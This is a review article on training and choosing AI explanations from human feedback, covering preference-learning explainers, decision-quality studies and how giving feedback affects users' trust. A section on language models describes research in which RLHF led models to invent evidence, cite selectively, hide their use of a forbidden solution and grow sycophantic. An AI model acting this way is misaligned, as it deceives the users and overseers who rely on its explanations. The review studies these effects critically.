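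The study suggests that counterfactuals helped people play this game, and that UFCE made better use of the ranges participants had set than DiCE did. It doesn't show that feedback improved the explanations, because both methods used those ranges. A fair test of feedback would need a group whose counterfactuals ignored them.

The ratings were less clear. The UFCE and DiCE groups differed significantly on four of the 16 survey questions, including how well people had learnt from the suggestions and how confident they felt in them. Suffian and colleagues tested each question separately, and none of the four differences would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 tests. Trust in the system as a whole was about the same in all three groups.

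### Training the explainer on preferences

Developers can also use preferences to train the explainer, so that it produces better explanations from the start. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a technique borrowed from language model training. Its explainer describes a picture with a short list of claims, such as "yellow belly: yes". A second model, the listener, predicts the classifier's output from these claims without access to the picture.

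For each picture, the explainer writes four candidate explanations. The software ranks them by

accuracy of the claims + α × probability that the listener gives to the classifier's answer

Ranking four candidates gives six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected explanation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the explainer on these pairs, making it more likely to produce the preferred explanations and less likely to produce the rejected ones. The listener then practises on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats.

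DPO tries to minimise this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × log(new₊ ÷ old₊) − β × log(new₋ ÷ old₋))

Here new₊ and old₊ are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the explainer give the preferred explanation, and new₋ and old₋ are the probabilities they give the rejected one. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the old version. If nothing has changed, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 0.6 and the new version doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss is 0.36.

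The listeners in training were computer models, some with simulated preferences. For chest X-rays, one simulated a doctor who preferred medical terms, and another simulated a patient who preferred everyday words. The explainer adapted to both without making the classifier's answer harder to guess. For photographs of birds from 200 species, the listener guessed the classifier's answer 52.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% when training rewarded only the accuracy of the claims.

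Forty people then tried to identify birds from the claims alone, choosing from five species. Training for a listener generally helped, but the benefit of adapting to a particular taste depended on the bird. The researchers had trained one explainer to leave out beaks, tails and shapes, because most people might find these hard to judge. People recognised the American goldfinch 79% of the time with its explanations, compared with 52% with those of the unrestricted explainer. For Wilson's warbler, however, they did worse (36% against 60%), because the claims about the beak were useful. Asking users what they want is therefore better than relying on a developer's guess.

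Another limitation is that this method's accuracy measure checks whether a claim is true of the picture, not whether the feature it describes influenced the classifier. "Yellow belly" could be true and help the listener guess "goldfinch" even if the classifier had relied on the branch in the background. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only concepts that have a statistically significant effect on the classifier's predictions. On the chest X-rays, training the explainer for the listener improved communication but made the claims about the image less accurate.

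#### Training on rankings or ratings

Some developers train a separate model to score explanations and then use its scores as rewards. In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that the way this model is trained affects its scores. They trained it on five explanations for each question, ranging from excellent to nonsense. When they trained it to predict each explanation's numerical score, its predictions were too close together. In one example, the best explanation got 0.51 and a sentence about penguins and umbrellas got 0.48. When they trained it to put the five in order, the same two explanations got 0.91 and 0.13.

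The larger gap gives an explainer a much clearer signal. Training with the ranking model's rewards succeeded in 1,000 steps, while training with the bunched scores never stabilised. This is another reason to collect rankings instead of star ratings, besides differences in how strictly people rate. But only the best explanations came from people. The researchers made the other four levels from templates and fixed their order in advance, so the scoring model's task was easier than it would be with real human judgements. The explanations also justified correct answers to language questions rather than describing any model's behaviour.

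### How much feedback each method needs

| Method | What the user provides | Whose preferences the experiments used | What it assumes about taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREF-XAI | A ranking of 7 to 12 rules | Simulated users | Fixed weights that add up, with no contradictions |
| EXPLEARN | One score for each case, for dozens of cases | Rewards calculated from known answers | A fixed standard plus random noise |
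| MACHOP | About 30 comparisons | Simulated users, then 30 people | Fixed weights that add up, with some mistakes |
| Selective explanations | Up to 100 judgments of words in ten reviews | About 80 people, roughly half of whom also supplied the feedback for a second study | A word is relevant or irrelevant in every review |
| UFCE | A range for each feature they can change | Simulated users, then players of a game | The limits are accurate |
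| DPO | Six pairs for each training picture | Simulated listeners | One fixed taste for each type of listener |

These amounts are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty, but they place very different demands on a single user. Foschini and colleagues' participants judged about 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes. At that rate, 30 comparisons would take roughly three to seven minutes, which is reasonable for someone who will use a system every day but not for a patient who sees one heatmap. DPO uses six pairs for each of 9,430 bird pictures, or more than 56,000 comparisons in each round, which only a large group of users or a simulation could supply.

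UFCE needs the least feedback because users give it facts about their situation, so it does not have to infer their taste. The other methods assume that taste stays the same, at least for a while. But in the fat-content experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred one type of explanation when predicting the AI's answers and another when making their own decisions. A radiologist who trains an explainer during a quiet teaching session may want different explanations on a busy ward. It would make sense to learn separate preferences for each task and to check occasionally whether they still hold.

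### Testing explanations before users rate them

A correctness test can limit how much ratings mislead an explainer. Suppose the X-ray classifier has relied on the marker, and the explainer can offer three explanations. The developers cover the area each one highlights and measure how much the classifier's probability of pneumonia falls. Covering a random patch of the same size lowers it by 0.02.

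| Explanation | Fall in probability | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the lungs | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| Heatmap over the marker | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Heatmap over the marker, with a caption naming it | 0.50 | 3.4 |

Software that follows the ratings alone will show the lungs, which had almost no influence. If the developers first exclude every explanation with a fall of less than 0.30, the software can use the ratings only to choose between the two marker heatmaps. It will pick the one with the caption, which is clearer than the other and just as correct.

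Adding correctness and approval together, as Teneggi and colleagues do with accuracy and the listener's success, gives weaker protection than a strict threshold, which removes an explanation that falls below it however high its rating. In a sum, a high enough rating can make up for almost any error. Suppose the total is the fall in probability plus α times the rating divided by 5. The captioned marker wins by 1.18 to 0.95 when α is 1, but the lungs win by 2.79 to 2.54 when α is 3.

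The protection depends on how good the test is. The proofs in the Sudoku study are always valid, so at worst users can choose an awkward one. A counterfactual is almost as easy to check. PREF-XAI's requirement is weaker because it compares only outputs, so a rule about cloudy lungs can pass even if the model uses only the marker.

A weak test does more harm when there are more candidate explanations. Suppose a test passes every correct explanation and 5% of the incorrect ones. If the explainer generates 5 correct explanations and 100 incorrect ones, about 5 of each will pass. If it generates 1,000 incorrect ones instead, about 50 will pass, and users are likely to find at least one of them more convincing than the correct ones. Developers who use ratings to choose from a large pool therefore need a stricter test than those who offer two or three options.

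Ratings can mislead even when the test is perfect. If the model relies on both the lungs and the marker, an explanation that mentions only the lungs can be correct but incomplete. Radiologists will prefer it, the software will learn to show it every time, and nobody will find out about the marker. Developers can prevent this by requiring explanations to include every feature with a large effect, so that ratings affect only the wording and order. They could also have the software regularly show reviewers a correct explanation that it predicts they will dislike.

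## Do explanations chosen for approval lead to better decisions?

Software that learns from ratings will show people the explanations they like. Even if all of these are correct, they may not be the ones that help people decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. A few studies have directly compared approval with decision quality, and found that approval does not reliably predict which explanations improve decisions.

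### A driving assistant that is often wrong

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people guided a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained why. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for those mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. The researchers told participants this, so they could catch the bad advice by reading the explanations carefully.

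The explanation was a sentence, a decision tree with one path highlighted, or a feature map (a picture of the road with coloured highlights). After every junction, people said whether they wanted more explanations of that type.

In the first study, 30 people drove nine routes, three with each type of explanation. They ranked sentences significantly above feature maps, and feature maps significantly above decision trees (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also accepted significantly less bad advice with sentences than with feature maps (p = 0.002).

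Decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, but people's mistakes were significantly less likely to be consecutive with trees than with either of the other types. Silva and colleagues think the trees helped people work out what they had missed and correct their idea of how the assistant worked. A developer who dropped the trees because of their ratings would lose this benefit.

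When the researchers grouped participants by their favourite type of explanation, they also found no sign that people performed best with that type.

Some mistakes had little to do with the explanations. Participants sometimes recognised a wrong suggestion but followed it anyway because it pointed towards their destination and they hoped it would be right this time.

### Balancing preference with performance

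For the second study, Silva and colleagues built an assistant that chose the type of explanation for each person. It kept two sets of probabilities, one based on the person's yes and no responses and one based on their wrong turns with each type. It then mixed them:

chance of showing a type = λ × chance based on preference + (1 − λ) × chance based on performance

A neural network set λ by predicting which way the person would turn. When it predicted the right turn, λ was high and the assistant mostly followed the person's preferences. When it predicted a mistake, λ was low and the assistant mostly chose what had worked for that person before.

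Suppose the assistant would show someone a sentence 70% of the time and a tree 10% of the time if it chose only by their preferences, but a sentence 20% of the time and a tree 60% of the time if it chose only by their performance. When λ is 0.8, it shows a sentence 60% of the time and a tree 20% of the time. When λ is 0.2, it shows a sentence 30% of the time and a tree 50% of the time.

Sixty people each drove three routes with the balanced assistant and three with one of four alternatives. The table shows how the balanced assistant compared with each alternative.

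| Alternative | People | Accepting bad advice | Extra steps to the destination | "Yes" responses during the drive | Preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | Balanced better (p = 0.018) | Balanced better (p = 0.038) | Balanced lower (p = 0.020) | No significant difference |
| Random choice | 12 | Balanced better (p = 0.033) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Balanced higher (p = 0.036) |
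| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The most important comparison is with the preference-only assistant, which got more "yes" responses, but people who used it accepted more bad advice and took longer routes. It also didn't get significantly better ratings afterwards, so giving people the explanations they asked for at each junction did not clearly make them happier with the assistant overall. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared more about reaching the destination than about having their preferences followed.

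This evidence is suggestive but weak. Only 12 people made the comparison, and none of its three significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing five measures. Silva and colleagues report test statistics but no standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much balancing helped. They also conclude that balanced selection is no worse than always showing sentences, but a comparison with 12 people could easily miss a real difference.

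The results also give little reason to consider preference, because participants didn't like the balanced assistant significantly more than the one that considered only performance. Both assistants were given the correct turn at every junction, information that most real systems lack. Hospital software, for example, can't detect that a radiologist is about to make a mistake unless it already has the correct diagnosis.

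### Learning from what people do

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes Ardent, a system that learns only from people's final decisions, not ratings. The person first gives their own answer, then sees the model's. If they remain unconvinced, they can look at explanations one at a time before deciding.

Ardent assumes that each explanation changes a person's beliefs like this:

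new belief in an answer ∝ old belief × how strongly the explanation supports that answer

Suppose someone is 70% sure that a blurry picture shows a car and 30% sure that it shows a truck. The model classifies it as a truck and gives an explanation that seems to the person five times as likely if the picture shows a truck than if it shows a car. The weight for "car" stays at 0.7 and the weight for "truck" becomes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the person is now 1.5 / (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 68% sure that it is a truck.

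Ardent uses a person's past decisions to estimate how strongly each type of explanation affects them, rather than asking them directly. It keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the past decisions. For each new picture, it draws one guess at random according to these weights and shows the explanations in order, starting with the one that should be most convincing.

Chan and colleagues tested Ardent on 32 volunteers and 70 small pictures, chosen because people or models often get them wrong.

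| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with only their favourite type of explanation | 75.7% |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% |

The researchers report that Ardent's advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.01). People in the Ardent group also looked at 31.4% fewer explanations than those in the random group.

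The comparison with people's favourites is somewhat unfair because participants picked their favourite after seeing a single example and then saw only that type, whereas the Ardent group could look at all five. The group with random ordering is the better comparison because it had the same five explanations.

### Approval, agreement and outcomes

Ardent improved decisions in this test, although it is designed to maximise how often people end up agreeing with the model, not how often they decide correctly. The researchers used the correct answers only to evaluate it.

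In the experiment, this didn't make people follow the model blindly. The model was wrong on half the pictures, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. Chan and colleagues argue that good explanations justify sensible predictions and expose nonsensical ones. To reduce the risk of manipulation, they also limited Ardent to established explanation methods. But if one of those methods made every prediction look convincing, Ardent would learn to show it first.

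Three possible rewards can favour different explanations. Suppose, as an invented example, that the X-ray classifier gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 80 of 100 films, and radiologists see one of two explanations with each film.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
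| Final decisions that agree with the classifier | 96 | 78 |
| Final decisions that are right | 80 | 86 |

Software would choose A if it learned from approval or agreement, but B if it learned from outcomes, because B helps radiologists reject 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and A helps them reject two.

Outcomes are harder to collect than ratings. A user can rate an explanation immediately, but confirming a diagnosis may take weeks. Some training methods try to get around this. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the result of a person or a language model acting on a chatbot's advice, such as by buying a product. The evaluator gives feedback only after seeing whether the product met the buyer's needs. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model's explanations using the quality of the decisions they lead to. It cites a 2021 study in which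 the most beneficial form of decision support received the worst ratings.

Developers who reward outcomes still need to test correctness separately, because an explainer that highlights random words or punctuation, an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, would receive a high reward.

### Explanations that invite useful feedback

An explanation can also affect later decisions by determining what feedback people can give. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, found that this role can conflict with accuracy. Their method lets people correct a complicated model by responding to the terms in its explanations. They added it to a website that recommends computer science papers. The site showed four explanatory terms with each recommendation, and users could give each term a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

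An explanation is most accurate when it shows the terms that contributed most to the recommendation. But if a user gives "fairness" a thumbs-up, the system recommends more papers about fairness, and "fairness" then appears in the explanation for nearly all of them. The user has already judged that term and soon has no new terms to respond to. Lee and colleagues call this the explanation-action trade-off.

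Their solution was to choose terms partly at random:

chance of showing a term ∝ (its contribution to the recommendation)^γ

Suppose three terms contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If γ is 1, their chances of being picked first are 40%, 33% and 27%. If γ is 4, as in Lee and colleagues' work, the chances are 60%, 29% and 12%. A larger γ makes the system more likely to pick the strongest term first.

The researchers checked the trade-off using the feeds of 300 users. If the system had always shown the strongest terms, users who had given more feedback would have seen fewer distinct terms. With the random choice, the number of distinct terms stayed roughly constant.

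There is much stronger evidence that users approved of LIMEADE than that their extra feedback improved its recommendations. In a study with 21 people, all felt they had more control with LIMEADE than with a version without explanations, and 17 trusted it more. When they rated new recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the ratings did not differ significantly, and the averages slightly favoured the version without explanations. However, a simulation based on 30 other users' feeds found a small but significant improvement.

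Explaining paper recommendations with a less influential term does little harm. For medical explanations, developers could avoid the trade-off by showing the strongest influences as the explanation and listing other features separately for people to judge.

### Language models trained on approval

Developers have used human approval on a much larger scale to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgments of answers, and developers train the language model to earn high scores from it. Answers often include explanations, so this training can reward a model for giving explanations that sound right.

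#### The 2024 experiment and its critics

The best-known test of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). A small language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increased the share of outputs that people judged correct by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed how many were actually correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. After training, the model sometimes invented evidence from the story or cited only the parts that supported its answer.

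However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training setup. The software cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the language model didn't have enough information to work out the answer. The reward model was not given the stories. Both models therefore had little information beyond how convincing the argument sounded.

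When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups with a newer language model and the full stories, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the trained model might still mislead people. But the original experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more persuasive without making them more correct.

The study by Wen and colleagues may still show what happens when the judge can't check the answer. They defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators also have limited information. That defence is questionable for questions about a story, since a developer could supply the story. It is more convincing for explanations of a model, because the reader usually can't see how the model reached its output.

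#### Rewarding a model for hiding its reasons

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied a case where the judge, a reward model, sees only the text. They gave a language model maths problems with a "math book" that could contain the solution, and told it not to use that solution. The reward model gave high scores to correct answers, but lower scores if the explanation mentioned using the book. The easiest way to get a high score was therefore to use the solution without mentioning it.

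When the researchers had the model write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%. The share of explanations that mentioned the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Training the model on the reward model's preferences gave less consistent results. In a second task, the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about people's jobs. The share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model but was almost unchanged, at 13.2%, with another. On the maths problems, the share rose only slightly, from 24.8% to 25.7% or 27.2%, depending on the reward model.

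Ferreira and colleagues then removed the forbidden clue from the prompt and ran the language model again. If its answer changed, they added a note to the original response saying that the model had used the clue, so the reward model could penalise that response. In the pronoun task, this reduced the figure from 20.8% to between 10.7% and 12.3%, depending on how they decided when to add the note. The benefit was smaller and less consistent on the maths problems. Developers must also know in advance which clue to remove, as they would with the X-ray marker.

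#### Satisfaction and misleading language

Other work looks at language models' answers more generally. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also made several kinds of misleading language more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can push a model towards agreeing with its users.

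Making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate, even without training on approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), telling models to use plenty of information was the most effective instruction for changing people's political views, but it also made the models' claims less accurate.

### Do persuasive explanations help people decide?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from language models made people rely more on an AI's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or the prediction alone. In another 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions of a model's answers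 from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated how helpful each explanation was and judged whether the AI's answer was correct. When they found an explanation helpful, they accepted more wrong answers and were less accurate overall. This is weaker evidence against choosing explanations for approval than it seems, because most of the answers with disliked explanations were wrong. People who distrusted an answer because they disliked its explanation would usually have been right, whatever the explanation contained.

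### Formats that make errors easier to find

Approval and performance can also improve together. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of presenting the same reasoning to 125 students, who checked solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. The others used an interactive format that showed the reasoning as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a diagram. All three interactive formats gave each quantity its own colour and let students move through the steps at their own pace.

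| Format | Correctly judged whether the solution was right | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format helped people judge the solutions significantly better than ordinary text did, with effect sizes (r) of 0.32 for interactive text, 0.38 for interactive code and 0.51 for the interactive diagram. The time people took did not differ significantly between formats. People who used the interactive formats rated them higher for engagement and overall satisfaction than the other group rated ordinary text.

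The middle column, which covers finding the wrong step, is the more convincing evidence. Nine of the ten solutions each person saw contained a planted error, so someone could have scored 90% in the first column by marking every solution wrong without reading it, but could not have found the wrong step that way. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study also provides little evidence on whether the interactive formats caused false alarms.

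These formats work because people can check the arithmetic, whereas a radiologist can't check a heatmap in the same way. Checking the arithmetic doesn't tell people whether the model reached its answer by the written steps, but for a maths problem they may not need to know.

### The case for approval

The driving and maths studies both included a format that people liked and that helped them avoid mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same on questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. People who saw a language model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's prediction and 55.5% for those who saw explanations by experts. They also corrected the most AI errors (47.5%) and gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so a developer who chose by ratings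 here would have picked a format that also improved decisions.

Approval also affects whether people read an explanation. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, even the group with random ordering looked at fewer explanations as the task went on, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Suppose an explanation helps radiologists catch 30% of the classifier's errors when they read it, but they find it tedious and read it only 40% of the time. Overall, it will help them catch 12% of the errors. A more pleasant explanation that helps them catch 20% when they read it, and that they read 90% of the time, will help them catch 18%.

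A developer who tested both explanations in a laboratory, where participants have to read everything, would pick the wrong one. A trial that measures decisions in normal use would also count the cases where people don't read the explanation. If such a trial isn't practical, the developer can treat a low rating as a warning that people may stop reading, and try making the explanation shorter or clearer before replacing it with one that reveals fewer errors.

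## How does giving feedback affect the people who give it?

People form an opinion of a system as they judge its explanations. A radiologist who spends a month correcting heatmaps might come to distrust a classifier that is usually right, or might trust it too much because they think it is learning from their corrections. Either attitude could change how they treat the classifier's next diagnosis and how they judge later explanations, and developers want to use those judgments as data.

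### Correcting a face detector

Research on human teams gave some reason to expect that giving feedback would increase trust. People place more trust in a leader who considers their input, and less in one who asks for it and then ignores it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested whether the same applies to software.

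The study's 153 participants looked at 90 pictures in three rounds. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces, with mistakes in 18 of the pictures, and presented the boxes as the work of an AI. One group fixed each mistake by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group only marked each picture as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers at the end. Within each group, the accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

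People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less (p < 0.01 for both). Honeycutt and colleagues had expected feedback to increase trust when the system improved and reduce it when the system didn't, but found no sign that the effect depended on whether the system improved. They suspect that people remember a mistake better when they have to fix it. The effects were small, with the type of feedback accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy and 5% in trust.

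The two groups differed in more than one way, because those who corrected boxes also believed that the system was learning from them. The first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of that belief. Of the 107 people analysed, some corrected boxes and others gave right-or-wrong feedback. Each group included people who believed that the system was updating and people who didn't. The system was always 80% accurate.

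Participants who corrected boxes judged the system's change over time more negatively than those who gave simple answers, though this result only just reached significance (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05). Believing that the system was updating did not significantly affect any measure. All the groups tended to think the system had got worse between the first and last rounds.

Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively right answer, whether or not the system improved. That claim describes the 2020 result. In the new experiment, feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, although the effect on estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). The new experiment also couldn't test whether improvement matters, because the system's accuracy never changed. It isn't an independent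 replication, since two of its four groups consisted of people from the 2020 experiment.

The two experiments also differ in which opinions feedback affected. In the 2020 experiment, correcting boxes affected people's trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, but not their ratings of how it had changed. In the 2026 experiment, it affected only those ratings. Fixing obvious mistakes may well make people think less of a system, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests.

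### Choosing the relevant words

The task in the other two experiments was closer to judging an explanation. A classifier sorted textbook passages into computer science or history and listed the five words that had contributed most to each answer. All participants rated how relevant these words were. One group thought the ratings were only for quality control. A second group also corrected wrong answers and believed that the system would learn from their feedback. A third group did all of this and also listed the five words they considered most relevant. Each of the three rounds had 15 passages, and the classifier was right on 80% of them.

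| Experiment | People analysed | Task | Estimated accuracy | Trust | Rated change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Correct face boxes | Lower | Lower | No significant effect |
| 2026, first | 107 | Correct face boxes | No significant effect | No significant effect | More negative |
| 2026, second | 144 | Choose relevant words | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not reported |
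| 2026, third | 94 | Choose relevant words | No significant effect | No significant effect | Not reported |

The last three columns show the effect of giving more detailed feedback. In the text experiments, it had no significant effect on how relevant people found the system's words either. But the third experiment had only about 30 people per group and could have missed a small effect, so feedback could still do harm in such tasks.

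People in the text experiments also thought that the unchanging classifier was improving. In the second experiment, their estimates of its accuracy rose in every round. Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order of the passages in the third experiment to test whether it had caused this. Estimates were still higher in the last round than in the first, and people also rated the system's words as more relevant. Feedback can't fully explain this illusion, because the group that gave none had it too. The researchers suggest that people gradually adjusted their own idea of what mattered to fit the system's words.

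The researchers attribute the contrast between the tasks to subjectivity. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so correcting it feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system their own way of judging. But the researchers never varied subjectivity within one task, and the tasks differed in other ways. For example, the text classifier showed reasons for its answers, whereas a box around a face is part of the answer.

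A radiologist's feedback could point out a clear mistake, such as a model treating a metal marker as a sign of pneumonia. It could also be a judgment on which two good radiologists could disagree, such as which patch of lung matters most.

### Explanations that people can't respond to

Software could also show explanations without letting anyone respond to them. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020). Participants imagined they were sorting their boss's email and reviewed a classifier's labels of "hockey" or "baseball" on 20 messages. Half of them saw the classifier's three most influential words highlighted. A third gave the model no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its labels, and a third told it which three words it should have used. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 people each time, first with a model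 that was about 76% accurate on test emails and then with one that was about 94% accurate.

With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. People were therefore most frustrated and least trusting when they saw an explanation but couldn't respond to it. Explanations did about as much harm whether or not people could give feedback, so the results don't quite support Smith-Renner and colleagues' prediction that people would be frustrated because they could see a flaw and not fix it. In their comments, participants mostly complained that the model wasn't good enough, which the highlighted words had made obvious.

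With the stronger model, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. But among people who saw no explanations, those who had to supply words as feedback trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers shouldn't ask for detailed feedback without explaining the model's answer, though this comparison shows only that asking for it reduced trust when there was no explanation.

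Feedback increased trust in the weaker email classifier but reduced it in the 2020 face detector, perhaps partly because the studies asked different questions. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort the boss's emails, and many expected it to improve before then. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system "performs reliably", which is about the present. People who supplied words to the weaker email classifier also thought it was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. They may have thought worse of the model they had seen but been more hopeful about the next version.

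#### Expecting the model to improve

Many people expected the model to improve even when they had given it no feedback to learn from. With the weaker model, 47% of those who gave no feedback expected it to do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who confirmed or corrected labels and 76% of those who supplied words. When people saw an email that the model had got wrong, 53% of those who had given no feedback thought the model would now get that email right. Only 13% of that group explained that the model wouldn't improve because it had nothing to learn from.

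Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback to the model to see what it was worth.

| Feedback on 20 emails | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Confirmed or corrected labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Supplied important words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

The same effort improved the weaker model by nearly ten percentage points but the stronger one by less than two. People who correct an already accurate model are therefore likely to be disappointed, even if their feedback is just as good.

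### Does giving feedback help people understand the model?

The systems in these experiments never used the feedback while people were judging them. *Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload Through Interactive Process* (Kim, Koh and colleagues, 2020) studied a film recommender that did. It showed how much each feature, such as an actor or a genre, counted towards a recommendation. Twelve people could move sliders to change these weights and then get new recommendations. Another 12 could only click "like" or "dislike".

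The group with sliders scored significantly higher on a measure that combined reported understanding with the number of recommendations people liked (p < 0.01). However, the first part probably measured agreement with the explanations more than understanding. People marked ten explanations as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Their score went up for each explanation they marked correct and down for each one they marked incorrect, so someone who understood the system well enough to see that all ten were wrong would have received the lowest possible score.

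Another problem with the comparison is that both groups could give feedback. One group could use sliders to correct a particular reason for a recommendation, while the other could only reject the recommendation without saying why. If someone clicked "dislike" without having moved the sliders, the software halved the weight of every feature, and the researchers didn't tell people this. The sliders may also have produced better recommendations, which would raise the score even if nobody understood the system any better. It is reasonable to conclude that people were happier with a system they could control precisely, but not that controlling it taught them how it worked.

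### Does the order of explanations distort verdicts?

If giving feedback changes people's opinion of a system, that opinion could change their later feedback. Their feedback could then depend on the order in which they see the explanations, which psychologists call an order effect. For example, a radiologist who sees ten good heatmaps first might accept the eleventh without checking it carefully, while one who sees ten bad ones first might reject all the rest.

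Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found signs of such an effect in a study with 110 students. The students used an AI search tool to check whether the staff in 30 cooking videos had followed nine kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Some students started with rules involving things the AI recognised well, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

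Students who saw the AI's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules, probably because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Explanations didn't solve either problem. They made students more confident when predicting the AI's output, but the predictions were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations.

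However, these students couldn't correct the tool's explanations the way people do in explanatory interactive learning. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two experiments designed to resemble that process, with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred pictures, each containing one face and a box placed by a fictitious model, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

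In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 pictures, and the box was right in 60% of them. Most of the wrong boxes came in the first half for one group and in the second half for another, while for a third they were evenly spread. The researchers measured the quality of people's feedback by how much of the correct area their final box covered, where 1 is perfect. The groups' averages were 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75.

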